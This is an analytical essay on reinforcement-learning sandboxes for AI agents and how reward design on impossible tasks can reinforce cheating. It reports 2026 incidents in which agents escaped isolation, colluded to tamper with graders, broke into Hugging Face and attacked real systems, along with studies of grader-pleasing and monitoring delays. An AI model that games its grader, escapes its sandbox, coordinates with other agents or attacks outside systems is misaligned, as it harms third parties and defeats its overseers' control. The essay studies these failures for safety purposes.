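*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trains software agents in sandboxes. The model attempts a task in a sandbox, where it reads files, runs commands and sees the results. Software then scores the attempt, for example by running tests on the finished code. Developers who only want to measure a model skip the update that would follow in training, so its policy doesn't change.

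*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's version for coding tasks, which uses two sandboxes per attempt. The agent gets a copy of the faulty program and a description of the fault. When it stops, software copies its changes into a separate sandbox and runs the official tests there. This makes cheating harder, but not impossible. An earlier agent had bypassed the tests by adding a configuration file, so Amazon no longer copies such files into the test sandbox.

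Unlike a video game emulator, which contains everything the agent can affect, a sandbox runs real software on a real machine inside a company's network, and only access rules separate it from everything else. These rules often need exceptions, because many tasks require the agent to install software packages. They can also fail without anyone noticing. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes that were labelled as cut off from the internet, and all six could reach it, because the program that created them had never installed the block.

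Training these agents takes a very large number of attempts. Reflection's model Beam made more than 100 million in four weeks. One unit of DeepSeek's platform creates about 3 million sandboxes a day and has run 380,000 at once. Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs. Lambert (2026) estimates in the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that a leading model has about a million different training environments.

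### Rare behaviour at scale

With that many attempts, even very unlikely behaviour will occur. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something dangerous on each attempt, the expected number of times in 100 million attempts is

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 100$$

Testing the agent beforehand would probably not reveal the problem. In 10,000 test attempts, the chance of never seeing the behaviour is $(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%. By the same rule as for robots, developers would need about 3 million attempts without an incident to show that the rate is below one in a million.

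This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same, but it changes during training. A dangerous action that goes unrewarded may stay at one in a million, while one that solves a task can become common.

### What a reset removes

In training, each attempt usually starts in a clean sandbox. But in ordinary use, a coding assistant works through one task after another, and its files and conversation history carry over. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this carryover by giving three models up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or up to 40 programming tasks in a single session, then comparing the results with those from the same tasks in fresh sessions.

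On average, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved about as many tasks as before, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's average fell by 5.9 percentage points. But the models became less consistent between runs. The share of tasks that a model solved in every run fell in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. For GPT-5.4 on programming tasks, the average fell by 0.2 points, but the share solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

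An average success rate can hide this kind of change. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half averages 50%, and solves 50% of its tasks in all three runs. An agent with a 50% chance on each task has the same average, but solves only $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of its tasks in all three.

Some errors came from programs that the agents had written for earlier tasks and then reused. In one session, an agent wrote a short program that fetched contacts and stopped after 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Runs whose programs had such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose programs checked that they had retrieved everything. The agents chose which kind of program to write, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

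Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model without resets, on series of tasks within long sessions. On programming tasks, which it had not practised, it scored 6.0 points lower in a continuing session than in fresh ones, compared with a drop of 21.9 points for the same model trained on isolated tasks. Resets make training easier to organise, but an agent that always gets one has no reason to learn to check its earlier work.

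A reset also undoes only what the developers control. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) notes that fully resetting a phone takes several minutes and can't remove a social media post the agent has already published.

### Sixteen attempts at an impossible task

Amazon's training runs use group relative policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method in which the model attempts the same task several times. The group's average score serves as the baseline. For attempt $i$ in a group of $n$, the advantage is

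$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

As with any baseline, only attempts that score above it become more likely.

Suppose a task depends on a file that the agent can't reach, so nobody could solve it honestly. If all 16 attempts score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. But if one attempt finds the answer key and copies it, the average rises to 1/16, and the advantages are

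$$1 - 0.0625 \approx 0.94 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 - 0.0625 \approx -0.06$$

Training reinforces only the shortcut. It makes the other 15 attempts slightly less likely, including any in which the agent stopped and reported that the file was missing.

Many versions of the method also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives rare successes even more weight:

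| Attempts that score 1 | Advantage of each | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.94 | 3.9 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

This makes sense for a hard task that has a solution, because a rare success is the most useful thing to learn from. But the algorithm learns only from the score, and a stolen answer scores as high as one the agent worked out itself.

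Developers can create impossible tasks by accident. Yan and colleagues ran the official solutions to 500 programming tasks under different conditions, and the grades of 15 changed, including 11 (2.2% of the total) when the sandbox had no internet access. At that rate, cutting off the internet would affect grading in 22,000 of a million environments. Before training, Yan's team now checks that the official solution passes and an empty one fails, which only works for tasks that come with a solution.

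Developers can also reward an agent for honestly reporting that a task can't be done. As with Tab, the reward sets a threshold. With a reward of 0.2, stopping is better whenever the chance of honest success is below 20%. The shortcut still earns 1, so the grader also has to detect it. If stopping earns too much, the agent will abandon tasks it could have solved, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

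### OpenAI's training runs in May and June

OpenAI began training several new research models in May and June 2026, none of them meant for release. Many of their practice environments were designed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got online anyway by exploiting weaknesses in shared infrastructure.

OpenAI later reviewed records of the training, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. In one run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. This run contributed to the model that drove the July break-in.

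In its technical report, OpenAI describes two cases in which probing earned an agent a positive reward. In the first, the agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the task's set-up, got access to the hidden original and copied it. In the second, the agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time, so it took control of the machine and changed the time there.

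These cases closely resemble the example of the 16 attempts. OpenAI's algorithm may differ from Amazon's, but any policy-gradient method would reinforce an attempt that scored unusually well. This is the same kind of reward hacking as the CoastRunners boat's, but the boat could act only within its game.

OpenAI unintentionally set some impossible tasks. One involved a spreadsheet that referred to online documents the agent couldn't open. The company says it tries to fix such tasks, but that infrastructure faults and the number of tasks make it difficult to ensure that every task has a proper solution.

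OpenAI says this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. OpenAI is right to be cautious, because the only evidence is that similar behaviour became more common in training and then appeared in the evaluation. A stronger test would compare the model with a copy trained without the rewarded hacks.

### The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI was testing the model, not training it. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the model's full ability.

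The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on these. Some found a way onto the internet and looked for solutions there. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a small part.

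The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared service to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack, as Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. Those made up only 22% of the test, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

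$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

This is good evidence that tasks without a known solution caused the behaviour. It can't show how many of the 198 tasks were impossible, since some may only have been too hard for the models so far.

Most of the agents already had the right code for their task before the attack on Hugging Face. They had read a public version of the scoring program, which also checks whether a model used the intended weakness, so many kept working to make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's own version did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved these agents' scores.

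Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group that examined the records with METR. They found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But the investigation covered little outside 7 to 13 July, and its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response.

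OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same test, and staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI detected the July activity on the 19th, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

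### Two pauses and an incident in September

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous hacking.

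The company also introduced stricter isolation and more monitoring. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

On 20 September an agent working on an information-search task got past the network restrictions of its training sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The timing comes from Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*:

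| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert | About 12 minutes after the first successful question |
| A staff member acknowledges it | 3 minutes later |
| The training run should stop automatically | It did not |
| Staff stop the run by hand | About 2.5 hours after the alert |

Monitoring detected the problem quickly, but stopping the run took 2.5 hours, five times the 30 minutes allowed for ruling out a false alarm. A platform like DeepSeek's creates more than 300,000 sandboxes in that time.

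OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the incident was the first of its kind OpenAI had disclosed since announcing the new controls in August. Asking a chatbot questions is far less harmful than breaking into a company, but the incident shows that the improved sandboxes still had a gap.

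### Told that it was a simulation

Anthropic found four incidents in its own hacking tests. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
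| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped when it recognised that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

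In July Anthropic explained that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September it revised this account after further experiments. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless.

In the most informative experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This result is stronger evidence than the model's written reasoning, because the researchers changed the evidence it saw and observed what it did. In a similar test, the research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, which makes its original decision to stop look less reassuring.

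Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found seven runs with such break-ins, or about one in 69 million. Most of the records probably came from runs with no open connection, so this rate is misleading. Six of the seven runs, which made up the first three incidents, came from a set of about 141,000 records in which the company thought the model could have had internet access. The rate within that set was about one in 23,500.

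Anthropic found no single cause in its training. The biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement-learning records but did not become more common as training went on. In a simulated version of the incident involving Mythos 5, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. More training aimed at good behaviour may explain some of the improvement.

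### Learning to please the grader

A model that pursues what its developers intend and a model that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. For each version, the test went like this:

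1. The researchers made two copies of the model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.
3. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. The difference in how often they broke it measured how far the model followed the grader.

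| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it had learned that honesty earned reward, so it would have looked trustworthy in an ordinary test with an honest grader. On 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader also rose during training, though its strength varied from test to test. The results don't show how a released model would behave, because developers add safety training before release.

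Training a model to hack its rewards strengthens its tendency to do what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues measured an average shift toward the grader's preference of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an ordinary open model, and 86 points in a version trained this way.

They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on open reward hacking misbehave more in situations unlike those they trained on. Højmark and colleagues' explanation is that such models treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. A partial remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that it doesn't learn the hack as a way of defying instructions.

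If these findings carry over to larger training runs, the model could learn more from the shortcut in the group of 16 than how to copy one answer key. The July agents' behavior is consistent with this, since many had the right answer and kept going to satisfy a check they had read about. But the o3 experiments did not involve the model behind the breach, so the connection is only plausible.

### Faulty isolation, faulty reward or a misaligned model

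The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* attributes the Hugging Face breach to "a poorly configured sandbox". This explanation fits Anthropic's incidents better, since Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws rather than a connection someone had left open. In both cases, faulty isolation explains how the agents could get out, but not why they attacked anyone.

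A faulty reward can explain why the agents tried. An expert quoted by Scientific American says of the OpenAI agent, "It's not gone rogue", and argues that it cheated to do what it was asked. The attempts were concentrated on unsolved tasks, which supports this view, as do the hacks that earned reward in training. But Anthropic did not find a rise during training, which is evidence against applying this explanation to every incident. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also disputes that bad rewards are the main problem. It argues that reward hacking arises when updates push the model away from the main direction of its learning, and proposes restricting updates to that direction.

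Others blame a misaligned model. Some July agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part. Mythos 5's behaviour after its evidence was edited is even harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Yet Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for customers can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. The evidence therefore suggests that the models pursued their tasks recklessly, and there is little evidence that they had secret long-term plans.

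OpenAI calls the July breach an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, great persistence and misleading messages from other agents. The September incident makes that description less convincing. Rare combinations are also to be expected in very large training runs. Take 100 million attempts, of which 2% are at impossible tasks. If the agent tries to break out in one of every 10,000 of those, and one try in 100 finds a gap, the expected number of escapes is

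$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.0001 \times 0.01 = 2$$

These rates are invented, but the formula shows why the three explanations can all be true. Checking tasks lowers the first rate, better training lowers the second and stronger isolation lowers the third. The rates can rise during a run. If the first escape earns a reward and the gap stays open, nearly every later try could succeed, and the expected number of escapes would approach 200 even if the agent tried no more often.
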